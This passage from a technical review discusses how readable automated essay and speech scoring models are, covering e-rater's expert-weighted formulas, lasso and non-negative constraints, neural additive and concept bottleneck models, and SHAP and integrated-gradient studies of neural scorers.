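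The person who gave organisation 0% may still have thought it mattered. Some members complained that they could not mark down a badly measured quality without marking up the others, since the weights had to add up to 100. The weights therefore reflect their judgements of both how much a quality matters and how well e-rater measured it.

### How the experts' formulas performed

The table compares the marks from all four models with human marks and with other information about the students. In the last column, the agreement figures compare two human readers on about 250 essays, and the other figures are for the first reader alone.

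| | Version 1 | Version 2, usual weights | Informed committee | Blind committee | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a human reader, essay 1 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Correlation with a human reader, essay 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Exact matches, essay 1 | 43% | 41% | 39% | 35% | 59% |
| Exact matches, essay 2 | 48% | 50% | 44% | 37% | 63% |
| Correlation between a student's two essays | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
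| Correlation with word count, essay 1 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Correlation with word count, essay 2 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

The informed committee's formula ranked students about as well as the statistical one, but it produced a few fewer exact matches with human readers' scores. The blind committee's formula did worse on nearly every measure. Its disagreement with human readers is not in itself a fault, since the experts were supposed to depart from what hurried markers reward. But its marks were also less consistent between a student's two essays, and its weights were no better than the usual ones at predicting the marks that 687 of the students had received for other essays in the national assessment. Its correlation with those marks was 0.44 on essay 1 and 0.52 on essay 2, compared with 0.49 and 0.53 for the usual weights.

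The feature weights may explain why. Bennett and Ben-Simon list three features whose statistical weight on essay 1 was set to zero because the regression had given them a negligible or negative weight: similarity to top-scoring essays, the average length of the essay's parts, and word repetition. The blind committee had assigned these features 49% of the mark. A zero does not prove that a feature is useless, because another feature may already supply the same information. But the blind committee gave 40% of the mark to the two topic features, and e-rater could hardly measure the quality they were meant to capture. Attali and Burstein found that these two features were by far the least consistent from one essay to another. They correlated at less than 0.2 and less than 0.1 across a student's two essays, while most features correlated at around 0.45.

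The results for word count are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that a model's weights explain its scores. The informed committee cut the weight of length from 30% to 19%, but its scores then correlated *more* strongly with length than before. Ben-Simon and Bennett trace this to the extra weight on organisation and development. The organisation feature counts the essay's parts and the development feature gives their average length in words, so their product is roughly the total number of words. Even the blind committee, which gave length a weight of 2%, produced scores that correlated more strongly with it than a human reader's did. A weight describes a feature's influence only if the other features do not carry the same information, and most essay features overlap in this way.

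### When the experts judged their own formulas

For each committee and essay question, the researchers then picked 60 essays for which the marks from the experts' formulas and the human reader differed by two to four points on the six-point scale. They sent the committee both marks without saying which came from the human reader, and asked its members to choose one or supply their own.

The experts mostly agreed more with the human reader than with their own formulas. The blind committee's verdicts correlated with the reader's marks at 0.80 on essay 1 and 0.86 on essay 2, but with its own formula's marks at only 0.28 and 0.36. The informed committee's verdicts correlated with the reader's marks at 0.71 and 0.80, and with its formula's at 0.58 and 0.52, though the gap on essay 1 was not statistically significant. The usual weights also did better than the blind committee's on these essays,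 but that comparison is unfair because the researchers had picked essays that the committee's formula marked oddly. The experts were also stricter than both the reader and the formulas, with average marks below the reader's in all four sets.

About 70% of the reasons they gave concerned content or organisation, which they had tried to reward. Where they preferred the human mark, they often complained that the student had merely copied or reworded the question. One wrote "entire essay is verbatim from article". A copied article is full of words on the right topic, so such an essay could do well on a measure of vocabulary. E-rater normally had flags to catch essays that repeated the question, but the researchers left them out of the experiment. Still, the blind committee had wanted 40% of the mark to depend on what students said about the topic, but that 40% instead rewarded using the same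 words as good essays.

### New essay questions

If experts' weights capture something general about good writing, they should carry over to new questions better than weights fitted to one set of marks. Ben-Simon and Bennett tested all four models on about 200 essays for each of four further questions. They kept the weights the same but calculated the topic features by comparison with new sample essays.

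The usual statistical weights produced the scores that correlated best with human marks. Version 2 with these weights had correlations of 0.62 to 0.75, compared with 0.59 to 0.73 for the informed committee's formula and 0.50 to 0.63 for the blind committee's. The blind committee's formula matched the human mark exactly on only 21% to 25% of essays, compared with 44% to 52% for the usual weights. This was partly because its marks were too low on average, by 0.58 to 1.13 standard deviations. Rescaling could correct the average but would not improve the correlations.

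Ben-Simon and Bennett warn against concluding that the statistical weights were closer to the truth about writing. Markers are under pressure to work quickly and agree with each other, and grammar and spelling errors are quick to spot and easy to agree on. If markers rely on these errors for every question, weights fitted to their marks will transfer well from one question to another whether or not they reflect good writing.

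The researchers suggest a compromise in which experts start from the statistical weights and adjust them only a little. The informed committee more or less did this, and its formula gave 74% of the first essays and 70% of the second exactly the same mark as the usual weights. The differences in the remaining marks matter to the students who received them, although some came from how the researchers rounded the scores. The compromise's obvious weakness is that it starts from the markers' habits, which the experts were there to question.

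The choice of weights affects more than accuracy, because different weights favour different people. Both committees' formulas gave boys lower marks than the human reader did, by between 0.08 and 0.27 standard deviations. In separate work on the TOEFL, Attali found that test takers from Asia did better than others on organisation and worse on grammar, usage and mechanics. Moving ten points of weight between these features would raise or lower that region's average mark. If the formula is readable, the people affected can at least see that somebody chose the weights and dispute the choice.

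### What the names promised

Before they set any final weights, the committees learned what e-rater's terms meant and objected to most of them. Its measure of organisation was based on the five-paragraph essay and looked for eight parts: a thesis, three main ideas, support for each idea, and a conclusion. A fourth main idea earned no credit. A student who explored one idea in depth, with a thesis, some support and a conclusion, would have only four of the eight parts. The experts thought that a single well-developed idea could be enough for an essay like the one about saving a book, and said that the measure encouraged "a superficial, template-based approach to writing". One member proposed looking instead at how evidence supported each claim, which was much harder to compute in 2005.

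E-rater treated "style" as the absence of certain faults. The experts pointed out that it might penalise Hemingway for short sentences and Martin Luther King for the repetitions in "I Have a Dream", while missing metaphor and personal voice. They also objected that harder words are not necessarily better. In the version they saw, the vocabulary measure depended on the fifth-rarest word in the essay, so five unusual words could set its value however plain or clumsy the rest was.

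Essay length also affected the part of the mark attributed to grammar. For statistical reasons, Attali and Burstein added one to every error count before dividing by the number of words. An essay of 100 words with no errors therefore had a rate of 1 in 100, and one of 500 words had a rate of 1 in 500. One can defend this, since 500 words without a mistake are better evidence of skill than 100.

The weights did not explain how e-rater computed the features themselves. To count main ideas, e-rater identified the sentences that expressed them, using a program trained on essays that people had labelled. To find grammatical errors, it searched for pairs of neighbouring words or parts of speech that were unusually rare in edited text. A teacher could see that organisation had added 0.75 to a mark without knowing why the program had failed to recognise a student's conclusion.

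The features' names matter when researchers try to diagnose an engine's faults. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2018 finding by Ramineni and Williamson that e-rater, compared with human raters, seems to give too much credit for organisation and development. ETS's work on the graduate admission test had found that e-rater tended to overvalue long essays. These findings may well describe the same problem under different names, because e-rater measures organisation by the number of parts in an essay and development by their average length, and multiplying the two gives roughly the number of words.

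## Can statistical constraints keep a scoring model readable?

Each committee that weighted e-rater's features needed a day, even though other people had already chosen the features. Starting from a longer list takes more time because experts must choose features, fit a model, inspect it and try again. A computer can do most of this work if developers first rule out models that nobody could understand. A restriction applied before or during training to keep a model readable is called an interpretable constraint. One common constraint forbids negative weights, and another limits the number of features.

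### How regression can penalise a strength

Take two measures of how fast somebody speaks, words per second and syllables per second. Imagine that they correlate at 0.9 with each other, and at 0.6 and 0.5 with human marks. If all three variables are standardised, ordinary regression gives these weights:

Words per second: (0.6 − 0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.9²) = 0.15 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.79

Syllables per second: (0.5 − 0.9 × 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.9²) = −0.04 ÷ 0.19 ≈ −0.21

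People who produce more syllables per second tend to get higher marks, yet the formula gives syllable rate a negative weight. The weight is calculated correctly, but it applies to speakers who match on every other feature. Among people with the same number of words per second, those with more syllables did slightly worse. Hardly anybody can speed up their words without speeding up their syllables, so a teacher who read the weights as advice would mislead students by telling them to produce fewer syllables per second.

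A small change in the sample could also reverse the negative sign. If syllables per second had correlated with the marks at 0.55 instead of 0.5, its weight would have been +0.05, and the weight for words per second would have dropped to 0.55. This problem, called multicollinearity, arises because the data contain little information about how to divide the weight between features that are highly correlated.

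Removing the second feature barely lowers the correlation between predicted and human marks, from 0.61 with both features to 0.60 with words per second alone.

### Two constraints

Ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared differences between human and predicted marks as small as possible. Non-negative least squares does the same with one added condition:

minimise the sum of (human mark − predicted mark)², with every weight ≥ 0

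Developers first reverse features such as the number of hesitations, so that a higher value always indicates a better answer. In the example, the condition holds the weight for syllables at 0 and gives words per second a weight of 0.60, so no candidate will learn that a strength lowered their score.

The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, shortens the list of features by charging for weight:

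minimise the average of (human mark − predicted mark)² + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

The developer chooses λ, which sets the size of the lasso's penalty on weights. A feature keeps a weight only if it reduces the error by enough to offset the penalty. At a λ of 0.1, words per second gets a weight of 0.55 and syllables per second gets 0. At 1.2 or more, both get 0 and the model predicts the same mark for everyone. At a λ below about 0.04, the weight for syllables per second is still negative, so the lasso does not guarantee sensible signs. Developers who want both a short list of features and sensible signs have to combine the lasso with a constraint on the signs.

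Standard software supports these checks. The manual for RSMTool, ETS's open-source program for building scoring models, describes a field where developers record the expected sign of each feature's correlation with human marks. The program's report plots the actual correlation beside the partial correlation, which controls for the other features. For syllables per second, the two figures would be 0.5 and −0.11, so a developer could spot the change of sign.

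### An ETS experiment on spoken English

Loukina, Zechner and colleagues (2015), in *Feature selection for automated speech scoring*, tested these methods against an expert's choices. Working at ETS, they used answers to an English test in which candidates speak unscripted for up to a minute on each of six questions. Human raters had marked every answer from 1 to 4. The training set had 9,956 answers, nearly all from different people. The test set had 47,642 answers to other questions, from 8,101 other people.

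The researchers computed 75 features covering fluency, pronunciation, prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech), grammar and vocabulary. Many overlapped. For example, speech rate was measured in both words and syllables per second. For one model, a specialist in English-language learning who saw only the training set picked 12 features, and an ordinary regression set their weights. The other five models started from all 75 features. One kept them all, and another used stepwise regression, the procedure used in the first version of e-rater. The remaining three allowed only positive weights: non-negative least squares, a lasso tuned for the best fit, and a lasso with a higher λ, which produced a shorter list of features with slightly lower accuracy.

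| Model | Features | Positive weights | Correlation with human marks, one answer | Correlation, whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's choice | 12 | 100% | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| All features | 75 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Stepwise regression | 40 | 65% | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Non-negative least squares | 37 | 100% | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Lasso, best fit | 36 | 100% | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Lasso, short list | 25 | 100% | 0.65 | 0.84 |

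The model with all 75 features was among the most accurate, but nearly half its weights had the wrong sign. The short lasso used a third as many features and had no wrong signs. Its correlation was only 0.02 lower, though the difference was statistically significant. Loukina and colleagues acknowledge that the discarded information might have been relevant to speaking ability, and they suggest that developers could try to recover it by building new combined features.

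The short lasso's lead over the expert is less impressive than it looks in the table, because the lasso used about twice as many features. In trials on the training data, the expert's 12 features reached 0.61, the best 12 that the lasso found reached 0.63, and the short lasso reached 0.65 with about 25. Roughly half of the lasso's lead therefore came from choosing better features and half from using more. The effect of choosing better features may be slightly overstated, since the researchers picked the best-performing set of 12.

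The weights still needed constraints after the lasso had chosen a short list of features. When the researchers kept those features but set the weights by ordinary regression, accuracy stayed the same, but small negative weights returned in four of ten trials.

Two human raters' marks for the same answer correlated at 0.62, so the short lasso agreed with a rater slightly better than a second rater did. Over a whole test, however, the researchers expected two raters' totals to correlate at about 0.9, judging by other data from the same test, and no model got above 0.86. Raters' random errors partly cancel out when a candidate's six marks are added up. The lower correlations suggest that some of the models' errors recur across the same person's answers, as they would if the features missed something that person did consistently well or badly.

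One candidate for the missing quality is in the raters' instructions. They judged topic development along with intelligibility, grammar and vocabulary, but none of the five groups of features covered it. Loukina and colleagues did check whether the lasso's model covered the construct, but they compared it with the expert's model, which had the same gap:

| Share of total weight | Expert's choice | Lasso, short list |
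|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 58.0% | 52.7% |
| Pronunciation | 9.8% | 15.1% |
| Prosody | 8.0% | 3.5% |
| Grammar | 15.5% | 10.3% |
| Vocabulary | 8.6% | 18.3% |

By this standard the lasso did well. It kept features from all five groups and gave delivery (the first three rows) 71% of the weight, compared with the expert's 76%. It also doubled the share for vocabulary. But in both models more than half of the mark depended on fluency, and none of it depended on what the candidate said about the topic. No setting of λ could have corrected this, because the lasso can only choose from the features it receives. Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) say in *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* that such higher-order qualities, including the coherence of an argument, are very difficult to capture with hand-made features.

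The lasso saves an expert from searching through 75 features, but someone still has to judge whether the 25 it selects make sense. An expert could then add or remove features and refit the model, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

### Curves instead of weights

A regression gives every extra unit of a feature the same credit. If a model adds 0.004 for each word, the thousandth word is worth as much as the hundredth. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

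predicted score = constant + f₁(feature 1) + f₂(feature 2) + …

In a neural additive model, a separate small neural network learns a curve for each feature. The curve for word count, for example, could rise until 300 words and then go flat. The networks can be complicated inside, but each has only one input, so a person can plot its output and read off how much any value of that feature adds to the score.

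In *Explainable Automatic Grading with Neural Additive Models*, Condor and Pardos (2024) applied this design to short answers. Their main question asked middle-school students why a full glass and an empty glass make different pitches when tapped. Experts had scored 1,313 answers from 1 to 5 based on which scientific ideas each contained and how well it linked them.

To give the model a feature for each idea, Condor and Pardos took 34 phrases from the rubric, both right and wrong, such as "water is more dense" and "sound bounces", and added 28 key words. For each phrase, the program split the student's answer into every run of one to five words, used a language model to compare each run's meaning with the phrase, and recorded the closest match. A student who wrote "sound travels faster through air" could then get credit for an idea that the rubric worded differently. The researchers repeated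 this for five science questions from a public collection, with a new list of phrases for each.

They compared the additive model with a logistic regression on the same features and with DeBERTa, a successor to BERT that works from the full text. These are the average QWK figures:

| | Glass question | Five science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Neural additive model | 0.72 | 0.65 |
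| DeBERTa | 0.75 | 0.72 |

On the glass question, the curves closed nearly half of the gap between logistic regression and DeBERTa. On the other five questions they closed about a sixth, which suggests that the main limitation there was the list of phrases or the ban on combining them, rather than the straight lines. The evidence for any advantage over logistic regression is weak. Condor and Pardos report a p-value of 0.04 for the glass question, but from a one-sided test. A two-sided test, which would match their stated hypothesis of no difference, gives about 0.08.

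The curves let an inspector find faults. The two most influential features were the single words "density" and "higher", and an answer containing "higher" was more likely to get the top mark. But "higher" is correct only for the empty glass. A student who writes that the full glass makes a higher sound is wrong but still gets credit for the word. Since each curve depends on one feature, the model cannot make the value of "higher" depend on which glass the student mentions. Whole phrases such as "pitch higher in full glass" are supposed to solve this, but the list also includes "pitch is higher in air", which has similar wording and the opposite implication. A program that scores similarity may give both phrases a high value for the same answer.

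The model also learned a separate curve for each of the five marks, so 62 features produce 310 curves. In their main plot, Condor and Pardos showed only the eight most important features and the curves for the highest and lowest marks, to keep it readable. They plotted the curves for all five marks in a separate example. Those curves were jagged, with sudden jumps that the researchers doubted were real, and elsewhere the model had few answers to learn from.

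Developers can rule out some of the stranger shapes by requiring a curve to be monotonic, which means it may rise or stay flat but never fall. This is the equivalent of requiring a weight to be non-negative. *dnamite* (2025), the documentation of a software package for neural additive models, demonstrates this on patient data. Constraining the curves for age and two signs of consciousness lowered the model's AUC, a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.852 to 0.848. In scoring, a similar rule could ensure that a closer match to a correct idea never lowers the mark, but it would not make the marks fair. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), a paper on credit scoring, points out that such a rule fixes the direction of each effect but not the error rates for different groups of people.

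Multicollinearity affects curves as well as weights. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show this with artificial data in which three known features determined the outcome. When they replaced one of the three with a related feature that had no direct effect, the model's typical error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539, but someone reading its curves would infer a different cause. Flexible curves make the problem worse because one feature's curve can match another's more closely than a straight line could. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving experts several equally accurate models to compare, since choosing between them requires knowledge of the subject.

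### What a readable weight is worth

A constraint can produce a short list of features that explains little, as recent work with children's stories shows. In *Automatically assessing oral narratives of Afrikaans and isiXhosa children*, Louw, Sharratt and colleagues (2025) built a system to help South African preschool teachers find four- and five-year-olds who need support. Each child told a story from six pictures, and a speech recogniser transcribed it. The features included the length of the recording and a count for every word. An unconstrained regression would have overfitted, because there were over a thousand features and only about 200 children. For the Afrikaans storytelling score, the lasso set more than 1,140 weights to zero and left 55.

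The largest remaining weights for Afrikaans were on words such as *gelukkig* (happy), *eet* (eat) and *kwaad* (angry), possibly because a child who calls a character angry is saying something about motives, and the assessment rewards goals and attempts. But the model counts the word wherever it occurs, so a faithful explanation of a score, such as "your child did not say 'angry' often enough", would be a poor one for a parent.

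A language model given all the training stories as examples was usually more accurate. It accounted for 52% of the variation in Afrikaans storytelling scores, compared with the lasso's 20%, and correctly classified 89% of the Afrikaans children as needing support or not, compared with the lasso's 61%. These figures are rough because each language's test set had only 28 children. Still, they suggest that a readable model can lose much more accuracy than the 0.02 that Loukina and colleagues gave up, especially when the features are crude.

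Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, took the opposite approach and left almost nothing for the computer to select. Uehara, who works for a technology company, chose five features from earlier research on fluency:

- the share of time spent silent
- the average number of words between pauses
- words per second
- the rate of long pauses
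- the speech recogniser's confidence in the words

Uehara fixed the signs of the five features in advance and weighted them equally, so no human marks went into the formula. On 130 speeches by learners from Asia, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average fluency rating from about 80 trained raters. The median rater's correlation was 0.73.

The result is impressive for such a short formula, but the average number of words between pauses reached a correlation of 0.75 by itself. The other four features added almost nothing to the accuracy, though each has an equal share in the explanation. The formula was also predicting fluency, which pauses and speed nearly define. None of the five features depends on what the speaker means, so reciting a shopping list quickly and clearly would score well. Adding a language model's judgement of fluency raised the correlation to 0.82, but nobody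 can read that judgement the way they can read the other features.

Overlap between features would also make the weights in the short lasso model hard to interpret, even though all 25 features have weights with the right sign. If a model gives positive weights to both words per second and syllables per second, the split between them is close to arbitrary, and a candidate cannot improve one without the other. Adding up the weights by group, as Loukina and colleagues did, is more informative, but the groups also overlap, since fluent speakers often have good grammar. A better remedy is to design features that overlap less. According to Gao and colleagues, this was an explicit aim in later versions of SpeechRater, ETS's engine for scoring spoken English.

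Another option is to fit a separate model to each aspect of writing in the rubric. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) describes this approach for Estonian essays. The researchers computed 108 features, then selected features and fitted a regression for each aspect. They assigned grammatical features to syntax, for example, but still used some error counts for several aspects, which they admit is not ideal.

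### Constraints inside neural networks

Some researchers now constrain only the last step of a neural network. In a concept bottleneck model, the network predicts scores for a few named qualities, and a second, simpler calculation produces the grade from those scores alone. *EssayCBM* (Chaudhary, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses eight qualities, including thesis clarity, evidence use and grammar. A teacher who disagrees with a score can change it and get a new grade. Across four types of network, the constrained version was 79% to 81% accurate, at most 1.3 percentage points below the unconstrained version and sometimes slightly above it.

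An opaque network produces the eight scores. It learned to do so from labels generated by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the "evidence use" score roughly predicts how Gemini would rate the use of evidence. Chaudhary and colleagues warn that errors in these scores can make the explanation misleading, and they leave a comparison with teachers' scores to future work. AnalyticScore, the design in *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025), is meant to avoid this weakness by tying each feature to an identifiable part of the student's answer.

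In *REC-CBM*, a successor from the same university, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to label about 17,000 essays on eight qualities, and three experts resolved the inconsistencies. With its best-performing network on essays, the model graded 64% of the essays correctly, compared with 62% for the same network without the bottleneck. But its intermediate scores for the individual qualities matched the labels only 64% of the time, so about three of the eight scores for a typical essay differed from the labels.

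Zhao and colleagues also simulated a teacher's corrections. In the worst cases, replacing the predicted scores with wrong ones cut the accuracy of the grades by 30 to 45 percentage points, which confirms that the grade depends on them. Replacing them with the correct labels barely improved accuracy, so teachers who corrected the explanation could not count on a more accurate grade. The researchers attribute this partly to the final step, which had learned from the network's imprecise scores rather than exact ones. The qualities were also strongly correlated with each other, and the model allows negative weights, so the sign reversals that Loukina and colleagues had to rule out could occur here.

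Gao and colleagues constrain a network without making it readable. They fine-tuned a relative of BERT on transcripts of learners' speech and found that its scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the number of words spoken, compared with 0.66 for human marks. The network never received a word count, so they could not simply delete the feature or cap its weight. They changed what the training rewarded:

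minimise −(correlation with human marks) + λ × (correlation with word count)

At a λ of about 0.13, the network's scores correlated with length no more strongly than the human marks did, and accuracy remained competitive. The correlation with the number of different words also fell, because that number correlates with word count at 0.95. The correlation with the speech recogniser's confidence hardly changed. The penalty works only for a shortcut that somebody has thought of and can measure. Matching the human correlation with length also preserves any excess credit that the markers gave to people who talked for longer. Developers can set λ higher to discourage candidates from padding their answers, but accuracy then falls more steeply.

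## What can be learned about a scoring model that was not built to be read?

Someone who already has a neural network that marks well may want to know why it gave an essay a 3. Constraints on training do not help at that point, and researchers have instead tried dividing the score among measured features of the essay, dividing it among the words, and searching the network's internal activity for features that people would recognise.

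### Dividing a score among features

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members. The same arithmetic can divide a score among features. Suppose a model uses only length and vocabulary. With no information about an essay it predicts 3.0, which is the baseline. With full information it predicts 4.2. Given only the length it predicts 4.0, and given only the vocabulary it predicts 3.4. Each feature's credit depends on which one comes first:

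| Order | Credit to length | Credit to vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Length, then vocabulary | 4.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 | 4.2 − 4.0 = 0.2 |
| Vocabulary, then length | 4.2 − 3.4 = 0.8 | 3.4 − 3.0 = 0.4 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to the full difference of 1.2. On their own the two features would add 1.0 and 0.4, which is 0.2 too much, because this model gives less extra credit for vocabulary when an essay is already long. Averaging takes 0.1 from each. The general rule is:

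Shapley value of a feature = average, over every order, of (prediction with the feature and those before it − prediction with only those before it)

A real network cannot score an essay from its length alone, so the software fills in the missing features with values from other essays, many times over, and averages the predictions. The number of orders also grows quickly with the number of features, and ten features can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for estimating Shapley values without trying every order.

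### Two studies of essays about patience

Kumar and Boulanger (2020), in *Automated Essay Scoring and the Deep Learning Black Box*, trained neural networks on set 7 of the essays from the 2012 contest. Seventh-graders wrote these 1,567 essays, which were about patience and averaged 171 words. Two readers marked each essay from 0 to 3 for ideas, organisation, style and conventions, and the sum of their marks gave a score from 0 to 6 for each quality.

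Free language-analysis programs computed 1,592 measures of every essay. Kumar and Boulanger dropped those that hardly varied, one of each pair that correlated above 0.9, and all direct counts of words, which left 397. On 313 test essays, their basic networks gave exactly the right score 45% to 54% of the time, depending on which quality of the writing they were scoring. Giving every essay a 4 would have been right 33% to 46% of the time. The networks' agreement with the readers' combined marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), was between 0.65 and 0.73.

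This first study did not use SHAP. To find out what drove the scores, the researchers shuffled one feature's values among the test essays and recorded how many exact matches the network lost, a method called permutation importance. These features mattered most:

| Quality | Feature | Exact matches lost (percentage points) | Approximate number of essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | Second-person pronouns, such as "you" | 2.1 | 7 |
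| Organisation | Words for children and adolescents | 1.2 | 4 |
| Style | Variety of content words | 3.1 | 10 |
| Conventions | Variety of function words, such as "the" | 2.7 | 8 |

The rubric for conventions covers grammar, spelling and punctuation, but shuffling the number of grammatical errors lowered that network's performance by only 1.0 point. The measure of function words, which Kumar and Boulanger acknowledge depends partly on essay length, was the second most important feature across all four qualities. Essay length therefore still affected the predictions after the researchers deleted the word counts.

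Some of the other results are too small to interpret. Kumar and Boulanger list words about fetching and carrying among the features that mattered for ideas, and suggest that such words may show whether a student is telling a concrete story. When they were shuffled, the network lost only one match in 313. The researchers also take the lack of any dominant feature as a sign that the system would be hard to trick. But when features overlap, shuffling one leaves much of its information available in the others, so a quality that matters a great deal can look unimportant in each feature that measures it.

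In the second study, *Explainable Automated Essay Scoring*, Kumar and Boulanger (2020) applied SHAP to the style scores. They removed more of the overlapping features, leaving 282, but this time kept word count. Their most accurate network gave the right score to about 54% of the essays, compared with 46% for always guessing 4. A companion paper, *SHAPed automated essay scoring* (Boulanger and Kumar, 2020), applied SHAP to the organisation scores.

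SHAP can explain the score of a single essay, which permutation importance cannot, and it exposed several faults in the network. Word count alone could raise a style score by up to 1.5 points or lower it by up to 1.0. The network also raised scores for sentence fragments, which are grammatical errors, and lowered them for essays that had none. One student wrote only one garbled sentence, about breaking a finger. The readers gave it 1 out of 6, but the network gave it 3. The language-analysis software could not parse the sentence, so it found no errors and no direct objects. The network raised scores for having few direct objects.

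Kumar and Boulanger tested whether the explanations were faithful. They repeatedly switched off a random quarter of the features and checked whether the network's score changed by more than 0.1. If an explanation is faithful, subtracting the credit it gives those features should produce the same change. For the best network, the explanations were right 73% of the time when they indicated a change, but they indicated only 52% of the changes that happened. With a threshold of 0.25, the figures rose to 79% and 75%. A student who received one of these explanations could not have known whether it was faithful.

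The researchers compared these results with random explanations, which scored close to zero. This comparison was easy to win because they counted a random explanation as wrong if even one of its 32 features was among those switched off, which is almost certain to happen. They also concluded that deeper networks have more trustworthy explanations, because the figures improved from two hidden layers to four and from four to six. But the network with five hidden layers, which they left out of their significance tests, did worse than the one with two.

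The paper's only evidence that deep learning "really has pedagogical value", as its subtitle claims, is one essay that the researchers revised themselves. SHAP attributed the essay's low style score mainly to its short length and its repetition of the same verbs in neighbouring sentences. After the researchers corrected some spelling and punctuation, the essay scored 3.47. They calculated that more varied verbs would raise this to 3.65 at most. They then changed "patience is used" to "patience is exhibited", "can be rude" to "look rude", and several other verbs, and the score rose to 3.98.

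The gain was nearly three times the forecast, presumably because the new verbs changed other features too. "Look rude" is not clearly better writing than "can be rude", and a student who followed this advice would learn to raise the network's score by swapping in words from a thesaurus. Kumar and Boulanger left the effect on students' writing to a later study.

### Dividing a score among words

Scoring engines that work directly from text have no named features to which parts of a score can be attributed. They turn each word into a row of numbers, and a researcher can calculate how steeply the score would rise if one of those numbers rose slightly. This slope, or gradient, is a poor measure of importance by itself. For example, a model with one input might give a score that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 1. For an essay with an input of 1, the gradient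 is zero even though the whole score comes from that input.

Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, avoids this by starting from a baseline with no content and moving to the real essay in small steps. The credit for input *i* is:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model's score, x is the essay, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the essay. The integral is the average slope along that path. In the example, the slope is 2 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 1. Multiplying this by the distance, which is also 1, gives the input its full credit of 1. The credits for all inputs add up to the difference between the essay's score and the baseline's.

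Parekh, Singla and colleagues (2020), in *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism*, used this method on two neural engines trained on the 2012 contest essays. SkipFlow's designers had built it to capture how well an essay hangs together. The other engine, a memory network, compares each new essay with stored examples of every mark. The researchers ranked the words in each essay by their credit, then altered the essays and scored them again:

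| Test | SkipFlow | Memory network |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words needed to stay within one point of the original score, deleting the least important first | 31% | 51.5% |
| Share needed to get within one point, adding the most important first to an empty page | 45% | 52% |
| Difference in score after shuffling the sentences | 10% | 2% |
| Difference in score after shuffling all the words | about 7% | about 1% |

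SkipFlow gave 21 out of 30 to a list of 40% of the words from one essay, one point more than it gave the essay itself, though no reader could have followed the list. Parekh and colleagues call this "word-soup" scoring. In the essay they examined in detail, SkipFlow gave hardly any credit to words after the first 30%. The memory network used the whole essay but gave more credit to words such as "is", "was" and "my" than to words related to the topic.

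The attributions did identify words that affected the memory network's scores. Deleting the 20% of words with the least credit changed the scores by less than 1%, whereas an earlier study had found a drop of about 20% after deleting a similar number at random. But the best evidence that an engine scores words with little regard to their order comes from shuffling them, a test that does not depend on integrated gradients. If an essay gets nearly the same score with its words in random order, the engine cannot be judging the argument.

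The figures of 31% and 51.5% need more caution. One point is a small margin on the patience essays, which the contest scored from 0 to 30, but a third of the scale on questions scored from 0 to 3. The memory network's scores also depended only partly on the words. When the researchers removed every word from the patience essays, the scores that fell dropped by an average of only 6 points, or 20% of the scale. An essay with 18 points would still have had about 12 with no words, so it is less surprising that half of its words were nearly enough to keep its score.

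Parekh and colleagues also tested the common belief that these engines reward obscure words. They ran 15 nonsense essays from BABEL through both engines and found that rare words such as "legerdemain" and "propinquity" lowered the memory network's scores. Perelman had argued that e-rater favoured obscure vocabulary. Both can be right because the engines are different, so a fault found in one should be checked for in another rather than assumed.

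A later paper from the same line of work, *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, names two opposite faults. An overstable engine barely changes its score when much of the essay changes, as with the shuffled words, and an oversensitive one changes its score a lot after a small edit.

SkipFlow dates from 2018 and the memory network from 2017, so current engines may not score word soup. Both models started with a fixed row of numbers for each word, regardless of the words around it. BERT and its successors adjust each word's numbers to its context, so they can at least represent the difference between an argument and a list. However, they have their own shortcuts, such as the close link between scores and word count that Gao and colleagues found in 2026.

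### Looking for a rubric inside the network

Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé (2023), in *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics*, looked at what happens inside such an engine. Adamson works for Turnitin, which sells essay-scoring software. They fine-tuned Longformer, a relative of BERT that accepts long texts, to make four separate models for organisation, main idea, support and language. On questions that the models had not trained on, QWK with human scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.84. Their method has four steps:

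1. Run a set of essays through two of the models and record the activations, which are the numbers that the networks' internal units produce for each essay.
2. Condense the thousands of activations into a smaller number of patterns that vary independently of each other.
3. Compute readable features of the same essays and condense them in the same way. These included paragraph counts, word lists, the essay question, information about the school, and rhetorical relations, such as whether one clause gives evidence for another.
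4. Match a pattern to a group of features if the two correlate at more than 0.2, positively or negatively.

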